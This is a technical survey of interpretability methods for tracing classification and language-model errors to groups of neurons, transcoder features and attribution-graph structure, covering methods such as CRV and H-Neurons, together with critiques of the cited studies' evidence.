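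ExplaiNN limits the number of rules with the minimum description length principle, under which the best set of rules is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the rules themselves. Suppose 3,000 of 6,000 inputs activate b2, and the same 3,000 activate a2. Listing the inputs that activate a2 would take almost 6,000 bits. If the description already lists the inputs for b2, the rule b2 → a2 replaces the second list and takes far fewer bits to state. A rule can also apply when some of its neurons are inactive.

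In an ImageNet classifier, ExplaiNN found one group of neurons associated with huskies, another with malamutes, and a third with both breeds. For each class, Fischer and colleagues set the weights connecting its associated neurons to its output to zero. Accuracy on the class usually fell to zero, a much larger drop than when they removed the same number of random weights. The network often chose a related class instead, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander. This is good evidence that correct answers depend on these neurons, but the unaltered network could confuse the same classes for other reasons.

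To use the rules to study errors, researchers would need to separate the activations for right and wrong answers. They could then mine rules specific to each set, or count how often the activations for wrong answers break rules learned from right ones. Fischer's dissertation, *More than the sum of its parts* (2022), uses the term "differential pattern mining" for the search for patterns specific to one of two datasets. It applies this search to errors using words in the input, and uses neuron activations for a separate problem, explaining how a network reaches its decisions.

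### Sets of filters and rules in graph networks

The neurons of a convolutional layer are organised into filters, each of which responds to the same feature wherever it appears in an image. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, find sets of filters that are often active together. They identify the image regions that matter most to a prediction, list the most active filters in each region along with the predicted class, and apply frequent pattern mining to these lists.

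Some sets of filters are specific to one class, and others are shared between classes. In the network ResNet50, filters 1583 and 1634 respond to Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. In another network, VGG16, switching off about ten selected filters for each class reduced average accuracy from 71.6% to 45.7%, while switching off ten random filters reduced it only to 71.4%. This shows that the selected filters matter to the predictions, but not whether the shared ones cause confusion between breeds.

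Because the lists use predicted classes, the "husky" lists also include malamutes that the network mistook for huskies. Finding error patterns would require labelling each prediction as right or wrong, then either mining the errors separately or lowering the minimum support, which Meynen and colleagues set at 50% within each class. If 5% of the regions labelled "husky" came from mistakes, a set of filters found only in those mistakes could not reach that threshold.

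Graph neural networks take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. For each node, they calculate a list of numbers from the node and its surroundings. In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues (2022) mine rules that link a set of active components in this list to one of the network's two decisions. Their score favours sets that are surprising given how often each component is active on its own, and that are more characteristic of one decision than the other.

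An exhaustive search for these rules took over 69 hours on Mutagen, a collection of 4,337 molecules. Beam search, which keeps only the 20 best candidates at each step, took less than 20 minutes on every dataset. On Mutagen, removing the part of a molecule that activated a rule changed the network's decision about as much whether the rule came from beam search (0.514) or the exhaustive search (0.499). The best of four other explanation methods scored 0.177.

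These rules would be easy to adapt to errors, since the score already compares two groups of graphs. Researchers could group the graphs by whether the decision was right rather than by the decision itself, preferably comparing only graphs that received the same decision so that the rules don't merely describe it. The score gives more weight to the smaller group, which would help when errors are rare but could also exaggerate patterns that a few errors share by chance.

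### Patterns in the inputs that go wrong

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer et al., 2022) presents PREMISE, a method that mines a model's errors but describes them by words in the input, not by neurons. For a model that answers questions about images, PREMISE found that "how" and "many" together were associated with wrong answers, which suggests the model has difficulty counting. The method can also treat alternatives such as "color" and "colour" as interchangeable.

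PREMISE also uses description length. It compares the length of a single list of the inputs that contain a pattern with the total length of separate lists for right and wrong answers. The same calculation works for the neurons in the example, leaving out the length of the pattern's own description.

| Pattern | One list | Separate lists | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
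| a1 or b2 alone | 6.9 bits | 4.3 bits | 2.6 bits |
| {a1, b2} | 7.7 bits | 0 bits | 7.7 bits |

For the pair, a single list must identify which four of the ten inputs activate it, out of 210 possibilities. With separate lists for failing and passing inputs, it is enough to state that all the failing inputs activate the pair and none of the passing ones do. This score therefore selects the pair that methods scoring neurons individually have trouble with. Hedderich and colleagues suggest adding neuron activations in future work.

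The word patterns also helped to correct errors. A model trained to find names in news text had an F-score of only 0.61 on a more varied collection. Further training on sentences containing the top 50 error patterns raised it to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. Some of the patterns came from differences in labelling instead of a weakness in the model. For example, the two collections label "Wall Street" differently, and the second includes Bible excerpts in which nobody had labelled the names.

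### Checking neurons against words

Word patterns and neuron patterns could be used to check each other on a single type of error, such as wrong answers to counting questions. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 counting questions wrong and 3,600 of 9,000 other questions wrong. A group of neurons that simply responds to "how many" would look like an error sub-network, because it would be active on 16% of all wrong answers but only 5% of right ones. Among counting questions alone, however, it would be active on every answer, right or wrong, so it could not explain why the model gets some of them right. Researchers should therefore use PREMISE to identify the type of question, then mine neurons from right and wrong answers within that type.

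Researchers could also run the check in reverse, starting from a neuron group. If a group is more common on wrong answers to counting questions, they could compare the wording of the questions that activate it with the wording of those that don't. A word pattern might narrow the problem to, say, counting people. If no word pattern appears, the difference might lie in the images, such as how many objects overlap. By reading the flagged examples, researchers would also catch cases like "Wall Street", where changing the neurons would only teach the model a different labelling convention.

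## Comparing the computation graphs of right and wrong answers in language models

The table of active neurons used by the earlier methods is more complicated for a language model, because each neuron has a separate activation for every token in the text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each one from those before it. Researchers often use learned features instead of neurons, and graph how those features contributed to a particular answer. They can then compare the graphs of right and wrong answers.

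### From neurons to transcoder features

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which contains the layer's neurons, then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers the model keeps for each token.

These neurons are hard to use as units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated subjects, like the neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts. A neuron that responds to both multiplication signs and French verbs could be active during both a wrong answer to a multiplication problem and a wrong translation,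 even though the two errors probably have different causes.

A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates one MLP using units that are easier to interpret. If x is the MLP's input for one token and m is its output, the transcoder calculates

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁) and m̂ = W₂f + b₂,

and training brings m̂ as close to m as possible. The list f is much longer than x, but TopK sets all except its k largest entries to zero. Each entry is a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as multiplication. The better-known sparse autoencoder also produces a long list of mostly zero features, but it learns to reproduce its own input. A transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLP does to that input, so it can take the MLP's place in the calculation.

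In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each transcoder turns a list of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token. TopK sets this limit, which has the same role as the fixed number r in the backbone method.

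The imitation is never perfect, and the leftover m − m̂ can matter a great deal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier circuits made of interpretable learned features that still depended on the leftover, which researchers could not interpret. Removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model chose one token. Its nodes are the tokens so far, the active features, the transcoders' leftovers (known as error nodes, although they have nothing to do with wrong answers) and the likeliest next tokens. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the weight of an edge from node s to node t as

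A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s → t) measures how strongly the output of s feeds into t. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and w is 0.5, the feature adds 2 to the input of t.

Contributions add up in this way only if everything between the nodes is linear, and attention is not. The method therefore runs the model once, records how much each token attended to every other token, and holds those values fixed while it calculates the edges. It does the same for the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers. As a result, the graph shows what attention carried between tokens, but not why the model attended to one token instead of another. If a model gets a sum wrong because it attended to the wrong number, the graph shows how that number affected the answer, but not what led the model to attend to it.

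The full graph is too large to use, so researchers prune it. Zhao and colleagues keep at most 4,096 feature nodes and trace backwards from up to ten candidate next tokens that together have 95% of the probability. They calculate each node's total influence on those candidates, then keep nodes in order of influence, starting with the highest, until they reach a set share of the total, such as 80%. If four features had 50%, 35%, 10% and 5% of the influence, an 80% threshold would keep the first two.

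Birardi and Paulo (2026) say in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a typical graph for a short factual prompt has 600 to 5,000 features, in a model with only two billion parameters. An experienced researcher needs about two hours to interpret one such graph by hand.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, shortened this work by having a language model group features with related descriptions. They tested it on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to work out an unnamed state or country first. The method found a group of features for the unnamed place in 97 graphs. Switching the group off made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely, including on questions the model had originally got wrong. They also ran the method on raw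 neurons, which are still usable as units but harder to interpret.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether the graph of a wrong reasoning step differs from that of a right one. They call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV. They had Llama solve problems using a chain of thought, writing out its working before the answer, and then they split the working into steps. Some problems were arithmetic or Boolean expressions with up to ten operators, such as "(True or False) and True". The others came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems in school mathematics.

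For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, the researchers labelled each step in two ways. A larger language model judged whether the step was right. They also asked Llama to write out the expression after the step, and a program checked whether its value had changed. They kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. For GSM8K, they used only the larger model's judgments. In a check on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, the larger model agreed with the human consensus 84.1% of the time, close to the 87.3% agreement between people.

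Most disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake. If a model wrongly calculates 14 and then correctly doubles it to 28, it is unclear whether the doubling counts as an error. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding everything after the first wrong step.

They build one attribution graph per step and summarise it in three families of measurements:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the likeliest next token, and how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives.
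- Node statistics include the average and maximum activation of the features, the influence of the nodes, and the number of active features in each layer.
- Topological statistics describe how the nodes connect. They include the density of edges, the number of separate pieces, the length of the shortest path from an input token to the output, and how much of the graph passes through a few hubs.

A gradient boosting classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong. It consists of many small decision trees, added one at a time, each trained to reduce the mistakes of the trees before it.

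The main measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Shin and Kim used this ranking measure for image classifiers. Here it is applied to right and wrong steps, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
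| AUROC of CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| AUROC of best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| AUPR of CRV | 0.97% | 28.92% | 14.3% |
| Right steps flagged when catching 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks, by a wide margin on arithmetic. The best baseline on each task was calculated from the model's output probabilities or the raw scores behind them. Classifiers trained on the model's average internal state did worse, with an AUROC between 53 and 56. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, these classifiers worked best with token representations from before the first layer, so they found hardly any sign of error in the model's later calculations.

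That weak result makes it harder to judge what the graph contributes. A classifier trained on which transcoder features were active would be a more informative comparison, since it would use the same units without the graph. Zhao and colleagues did not report this comparison.

### What a high AUROC can hide

On Boolean logic, CRV ranks a wrong step above a right one about three times in four. But only 0.2% of the steps are wrong, so even if CRV mistakenly flags only a small share of the right steps, these can easily outnumber all the errors.

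The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) takes this into account. It is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are wrong as the detector goes from flagging a few steps to flagging enough to catch every error. A random detector's AUPR is about equal to the error rate. On Boolean logic, CRV's AUPR is 0.97%, which is several times better than chance but means that, on average, only about one in a hundred flagged steps is wrong.

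If 200 of 100,000 Boolean steps are wrong, catching 190 of them with CRV would also mean flagging about 79,000 correct steps. If 1,200 of 100,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, catching 1,140 of them would mean flagging about 36,600 correct steps. Precision on arithmetic would then be only 3%, even though arithmetic has the best AUROC in the table. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

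A classifier can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUPR of 4.49% on Boolean logic, far above gradient boosting's 0.97%, but its AUROC was only 61.71. The test data probably contained only about 50 wrong Boolean steps, so a few of them could change these figures considerably.

### How much of the signal is structure

Zhao and colleagues propose that errors leave a "structural fingerprint" in the graph. They tested this on arithmetic by removing one family of measurements at a time and retraining the classifier.

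| Measurements | AUROC | Right steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 45% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 39% |

Removing the topological statistics lowered the classifier's score the least. Without them, its only information about how the nodes connect comes from the influence scores, and it still reaches 90.89. Most of the signal is therefore available from the number of active features, their activation strength and influence on the output, and the model's confidence.

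The result gives little support to the view that the way units connect is what distinguishes errors, though it doesn't prove that the connections are irrelevant. The families overlap, since a graph with more nodes usually has more edges, and removing one family has little effect if the others contain similar information. Training a classifier on each family alone would show how much they overlap.

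Some of the signal could also come from text length. A transcoder keeps up to 128 features for each token in each layer, so longer texts have more active features, and harder problems tend to produce longer texts. Llama's final answers were right on 94.8% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. CRV still outperformed the other methods when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, so expression length cannot account for all of the signal. However, later steps still follow more text than earlier ones, and the paper includes no baseline that uses only text length and step position.

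CRV also builds its graph at the last token of a finished step. A language model uses each token to predict the next one, so this graph describes how the model chose what comes after the step, when it had already written the wrong number. The differences may therefore be effects of the mistake. Building the graph just before the step began lowered the AUROC from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean logic, but made almost no difference on GSM8K. A substantial part of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the step, though it could reflect the difficulty of the problem as well as a fault in the calculation.

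### Signatures that do not transfer

If errors had a common structure, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. The next table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

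The classifier trained on arithmetic scores only 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best baseline's 62.55, even though GSM8K problems also consist largely of arithmetic. Two combinations score below 50, meaning the classifier tends to rank right steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. A single classifier can learn all three tasks, but it needs examples of errors from each.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, found much the same with computer code. They applied the method to individual lines written by Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, and had another language model, GPT-4o, label each line as right or wrong. The AUROC was 79.89 on Python, 72.21 on C++ and 68.06 on Java, compared with 51 to 59 for the best baselines. But when tested on Python, a classifier trained on Java scored only 55.42, and one trained on C++ scored 53.18. He, Zhao and colleagues call the signals universal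 because these scores are above those of the model's own confidence. The loss of about 25 points suggests that most of what the classifier learned was specific to one programming language.

Errors also do not form a separate cluster. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the measurements in two dimensions, the wrong steps lay inside the region of the right ones, while other right steps occupied an area with no wrong steps. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) likewise found no clearly separate types of failure in an exploratory analysis of 57 wrong answers to coding, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Different errors may therefore need different explanations even within one model.

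### Changing a feature to correct an answer

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to look for features to change. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. The classifier's most important measurements pointed to an unusually strong activation in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the mistake and set the feature to zero. Llama then added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7, and correctly answered 147.

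In the other case, Llama had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It reached 41 correctly but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 instead, giving −41.

Zhao and colleagues report only these two interventions. Both worked, but the success rate is unknown because the paper does not give the number they tried. The paper by He and colleagues likewise describes one case in detail, in which switching off a feature changed a faulty line of a search program from "high = mid" to the correct "high = mid - 1". It also mentions other successes from strengthening features, without giving a number.

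In the arithmetic case, switching the feature off changed the answer, which is good evidence that the feature helped produce that mistake but does not show that it was faulty. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, and this one may simply make the model more likely to write "multiply". It would then be just as active when multiplying is correct, and switching it off could turn right steps into wrong ones. The source of the error would be whatever activated the feature too early.

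A fuller test would change the feature on many right and wrong steps and compare the results with those of other features. Birardi and Paulo used this kind of control in an experiment on US state capitals. They switched off the features associated with one state and its capital, strengthened those associated with another, and checked whether the model named the other state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features in the same layers. When they chose features by their influence in the graph, it worked for only 4.2%, so high influence alone was not enough to identify the features that mattered.

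### Graphs of answers that use retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model can still be wrong even when the passages contain everything it needs. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for right and wrong answers in this situation, using three collections of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each collection, they built graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct. Another language model judged which answers were right.

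They combined all the features at each token into one node, so their graphs show how tokens influence one another. They then calculated six measures:

- the length of the longest path along the direction of the edges
- the average number of edges per node
- the density, or share of possible edges that exist
- the share of three-node groups with no edges between them
- the share of three-node groups in which two nodes both point to the third
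- the highest PageRank of any node, a score that is high when much of the graph's flow leads to that node

Suppose a graph has four tokens, q, r, s and t, with edges from q to t and from r to t. It contains four groups of three nodes. In {q, r, t}, two nodes point to the third, while {q, r, s} has no edges. Each of these two three-node patterns appears in one of the four groups, so each has a share of 25%. The other two groups have one edge each.

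In all three collections, the graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer connections than those of right answers. They also had more disconnected groups of three nodes, fewer groups in which two nodes point to the third, and a higher maximum PageRank. Guo and colleagues describe them as shallower, more fragmented and more concentrated. Wrong answers also relied more on early layers, and right answers more on layers 8 to 18 of 32. The differences in the six measures also appeared in another model, Qwen-3 8B.

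The six measures provide fewer than six separate pieces of evidence, because some depend on others. For a graph with n nodes, the average number of edges per node is 2(n − 1) times the density. The share of three-node groups with no links also depends on density. In a random graph where each pair of nodes has a 10% chance of being linked, 73% of these groups have no links. At 20%, this falls to 51%. A sparser graph would therefore look more fragmented even if its organisation were otherwise the same. Guo and colleagues do not compare each graph with random graphs of the same size and density, which would show whether the three-node patterns add anything. The right and wrong answers also came from different questions, so some differences could reflect the questions themselves.

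Their error detector is a neural network that takes the whole graph and the summary measures as input. They trained it on half the graphs in each collection and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than that of asking the model whether its own answer was correct. They did not compare the detector with the model's confidence in its answer or with a classifier based on the six measures alone, so it is unclear how much the detailed graph helped.

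Guo and colleagues looked more closely at 667 questions whose passages included both useful and distracting information. More of the influence flowed between tokens of the question when the answer was right, and from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text when the answer was wrong. They concluded that the model had relied on passages that resembled the question without fully processing the question itself.

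The researchers tested this by changing the model's attention. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention between question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In the higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the newly written text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. When asked which character a singer played in a film, for example, the original model gave the singer's name. With the changed attention, it gave the character's name.

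This is broader evidence than a pair of successful examples, because the change applied to every question. But the researchers identified the problem on these same 667 questions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. They also did not try other equally large changes to attention, report how many right answers became wrong, or remove any subgraph. The experiment shows that giving the question more weight helps, but not that the shallow or fragmented structure caused the errors.

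### Graph statistics and recurring subgraphs

Summarising a graph is different from finding a part of it that recurs. We can see this in the example network if we draw an edge from each active neuron in layer 1 to each active neuron in layer 2.

| | F4 (wrong) | P4 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | a1, b1, b2 | a2, b1, b2 |
| Nodes | 3 | 3 |
| Edges | 2 | 2 |
| Density | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Longest path | 1 | 1 |
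| Contains a1 → b2 | yes | no |

The two graphs have the same shape, so no measure of shape can separate them. Pattern mining separates them easily because it records which neurons are active. CRV's measurements include the number of active features in each layer but not which features they are, so two steps that activate entirely different features can have the same summary.

Summaries of a graph, such as its density, have an advantage when errors have no units in common. If wrong answers activate different features each time but their graphs are always sparse, a classifier can detect them from density even though a search for frequent patterns would miss them. A classifier based on summaries can therefore detect errors well without identifying an error sub-network.

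Several studies from 2026 do look for recurring parts of computation graphs, although not for parts that distinguish errors:

- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt and turns it into a row of ones and zeros, with a column for each node or edge. It then clusters similar rows into families and describes each family with a representative circuit. Adding a column for right and wrong answers would give nearly the table that pattern mining requires.
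- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity. Much of each graph was particular to its prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.
- *StructLens* (2026) uses an actual frequent subtree algorithm. It searches for trees of eight tokens that occur in at least two layers while a model processes a single question, so the patterns recur across layers and not across inputs.

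*Circuit-Diff* (2026) deals with a practical problem in this kind of search. The same feature can appear at different positions when the wording changes, so matching nodes exactly would miss it. The method adds up a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, then combines the totals s₁ to sₘ from m wordings of one fact as

((s₁^ρ + … + sₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = ½, the result favours features that recur across wordings. A feature that scores 1 on each of four wordings gets 1, while one that scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the others gets 0.25. With ρ = 2, the second feature would get 2.

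*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a search for failures. It examines systems that let a language model remember facts between conversations. The model first extracts facts, then decides whether to add, change or delete stored ones, and later uses them to answer questions. For each of these three operations, the researchers built 200 attribution graphs, counted how often each feature appeared, and kept the 50 to 200 most common. They then traced a path from input to output by following the strongest edges.

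One cluster of these features, in a late layer of Qwen-3 8B, appeared in 45 of the 60 graphs that Mao and colleagues had set aside for testing, a support of 75%. In an ablation test, setting ten recurring features for fact extraction to zero changed the probability of the model's predicted token by 22 percentage points more than setting random features from the same layers to zero.

To find which operation was responsible for each wrong answer, they switched off 30 features associated with each operation in turn and chose the operation whose removal most reduced the probability of that answer. This method identified the right operation in 76.2% of 193 failures. A language model that examined the full record of the exchange was right in 73.1%, only about six fewer cases. Always choosing the most common operation would have been right in 41% by the paper's counts, although the paper reports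 51% for that baseline.

However, Mao and colleagues traced these circuits only on inputs that the model handled correctly, so the features belong to normal processing. The method identifies which operation a wrong answer depends on most, but it doesn't find a combination of features that is active only on errors. Whether a circuit traced on right answers can reproduce the model's mistakes is a separate question.

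None of these studies compares the support of a connected group of features on right and wrong answers. The material for such a comparison exists, since Zhao and colleagues released their labelled steps and transcoders. A search could proceed as follows:

1. Choose right and wrong steps of the same kind, such as additions at the same point in expressions of the same length.
2. Build a graph for each step at the token where the answer first goes wrong, or at the matching token of a right step, and combine nodes for the same feature at different positions.
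3. Mine connected groups that are frequent in the wrong steps, and keep those that are rare in the right ones.
4. Check the groups on new steps, then switch them off and compare the effect with that of equally influential groups.

The arithmetic data contain roughly 1,900 wrong steps, which should be enough for a recurring pattern to stand out. But 32 layers with 131,072 features each give about 4.2 million features and nearly nine trillion pairs, so the check on new steps would be essential.

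## Small groups of neurons linked to language-model errors

A language model has too many units to search every combination, but a classifier can weigh all of them at once and keep the few that best predict errors. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this with ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features. Most focus on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

### Selecting neurons with a sparse classifier

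In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA collection ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without admitting ignorance. They discarded questions with mixed results, so one lucky guess could not decide a label. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the answer in each response.

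For each neuron, they calculated a measure called CETT:

CETT = (length of the neuron's own output vector) / (length of the whole MLP's output vector).

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 3 and 4, its output is (6, 8), which has a length of 10. If the MLP's output has a length of 200, the neuron's CETT is 0.05. Like influence in the backbone method, CETT ignores the direction of a neuron's effect. Gao and colleagues averaged CETT separately over the answer words and the other words.

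They used these averages to train a logistic regression, which gives each neuron j a weight θⱼ and turns the weighted sum of all the measurements into a probability of hallucination. Only the answer words of hallucinated responses counted as positive examples. The answer words of correct responses were negative examples, and so were all the other words. (The paper's printed formula for the labels swaps right and wrong, contradicting its text.) Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty,

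λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …).

The penalty on each weight is λ times its size, which keeps most weights at exactly zero. A weight becomes nonzero only if it would reduce the prediction error at a rate above λ. If λ is 0.1, a neuron with a rate of 0.08 keeps a weight of zero, while one with a rate of 0.3 gets a nonzero weight. A penalty on squared weights would be close to zero for tiny weights, so nearly every neuron would get a nonzero weight.

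The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the classifier's accuracy plus the model's accuracy on TriviaQA when the selected neurons are suppressed. This choice therefore favours neurons whose suppression does little harm to the model's TriviaQA accuracy.

The next table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, with the accuracy for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as a made-up medicine.

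| Model | Neurons selected, per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
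| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons did better than random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on invented things. The groups are very small. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.02 per thousand is about nine neurons out of 458,752.

### Scaling the neurons and tracing their origin

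Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow false information in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obey harmful instructions. The average slope of this increase was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, apparently in percentage points per unit of the factor. They conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe.

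This experiment has no control that scales random neurons. It also doesn't measure how often the models answer ordinary factual questions wrongly, so it links the neurons to compliance more directly than to the errors used to select them.

To find out when the H-Neurons acquire their role, the researchers applied the same classifiers to the pre-trained version of each model, before instruction training. The classifiers still detected hallucinations better than chance in all six models. Instruction training also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most neurons. On a scale from 0 for the most changed neuron to 1 for the least changed, their average rank was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists after pre-training, although 0.58 is not far from 0.5, the average rank of all neurons.

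### Why a sparse classifier picks one of two similar neurons

A sparse classifier can give a misleading list of neurons when some of them carry the same information. Suppose neurons u and v have identical activations on every training answer, and the best predictions require their weights to add up to 2. Any split of that total between u and v gives the same predictions.

| Weight on u | Weight on v | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
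|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The sparse penalty uses the third column, so it is the same for all three rows, and the row the classifier returns depends on details of the software. A squared penalty favours the equal split.

If two neurons are similar but not identical, a trivial difference determines which one the sparse penalty selects. Suppose u and v have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the hallucination label. In the simplest case, a linear model that minimises squared error, the penalty gives v a weight of exactly zero. If swapping a few training answers changes the correlations with the label to 0.49 and 0.50, v gets all the weight and u gets none. The two lists of selected neurons then have no neuron in common, even though u and v carry nearly the same signal.

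Pattern mining would group u and v because they are active together, and suspiciousness scores would rank them side by side. The sparse classifier drops one of them because they are active together, so a list of H-Neurons is a poor guide to which neurons act jointly on errors.

### The five-step protocol

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested how far this problem affects H-Neurons. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, and kept two to ten neurons out of 348,160. Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower.

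Detection therefore replicated, but the comparison was with guessing rather than random neurons, so it doesn't confirm the advantage over random neurons in the original table. The labelling rule also counted refusals as wrong, so a question the model declined to answer ten times would count as a hallucination.

The protocol then checks whether the selected neurons are stable and distinctive. The results of the first three steps are for Gemma on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order.

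| Step | What it calculates | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlation | Each selected neuron's highest correlation with an unselected one | Above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the neurons | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| 2. Stability | Average Jaccard similarity between selections from resampled training data | Below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| 3. Sparse and dense rankings | Share of the selected neurons that also rank highest with a squared penalty | Below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
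| 4. Intervention | Effect of scaling the neurons, compared with random ones from the same layers | No effect beyond that of random neurons | Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on TriviaQA |
| 5. Overlap | Jaccard similarity between selections from different datasets and models | Near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

The first three steps match the example of u and v. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute among the unselected ones. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many random neurons also have a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron, which would help to know. They describe the thresholds as rules of thumb. On TriviaQA, a similarity of 0.47 means two lists of ten neurons shared about six.

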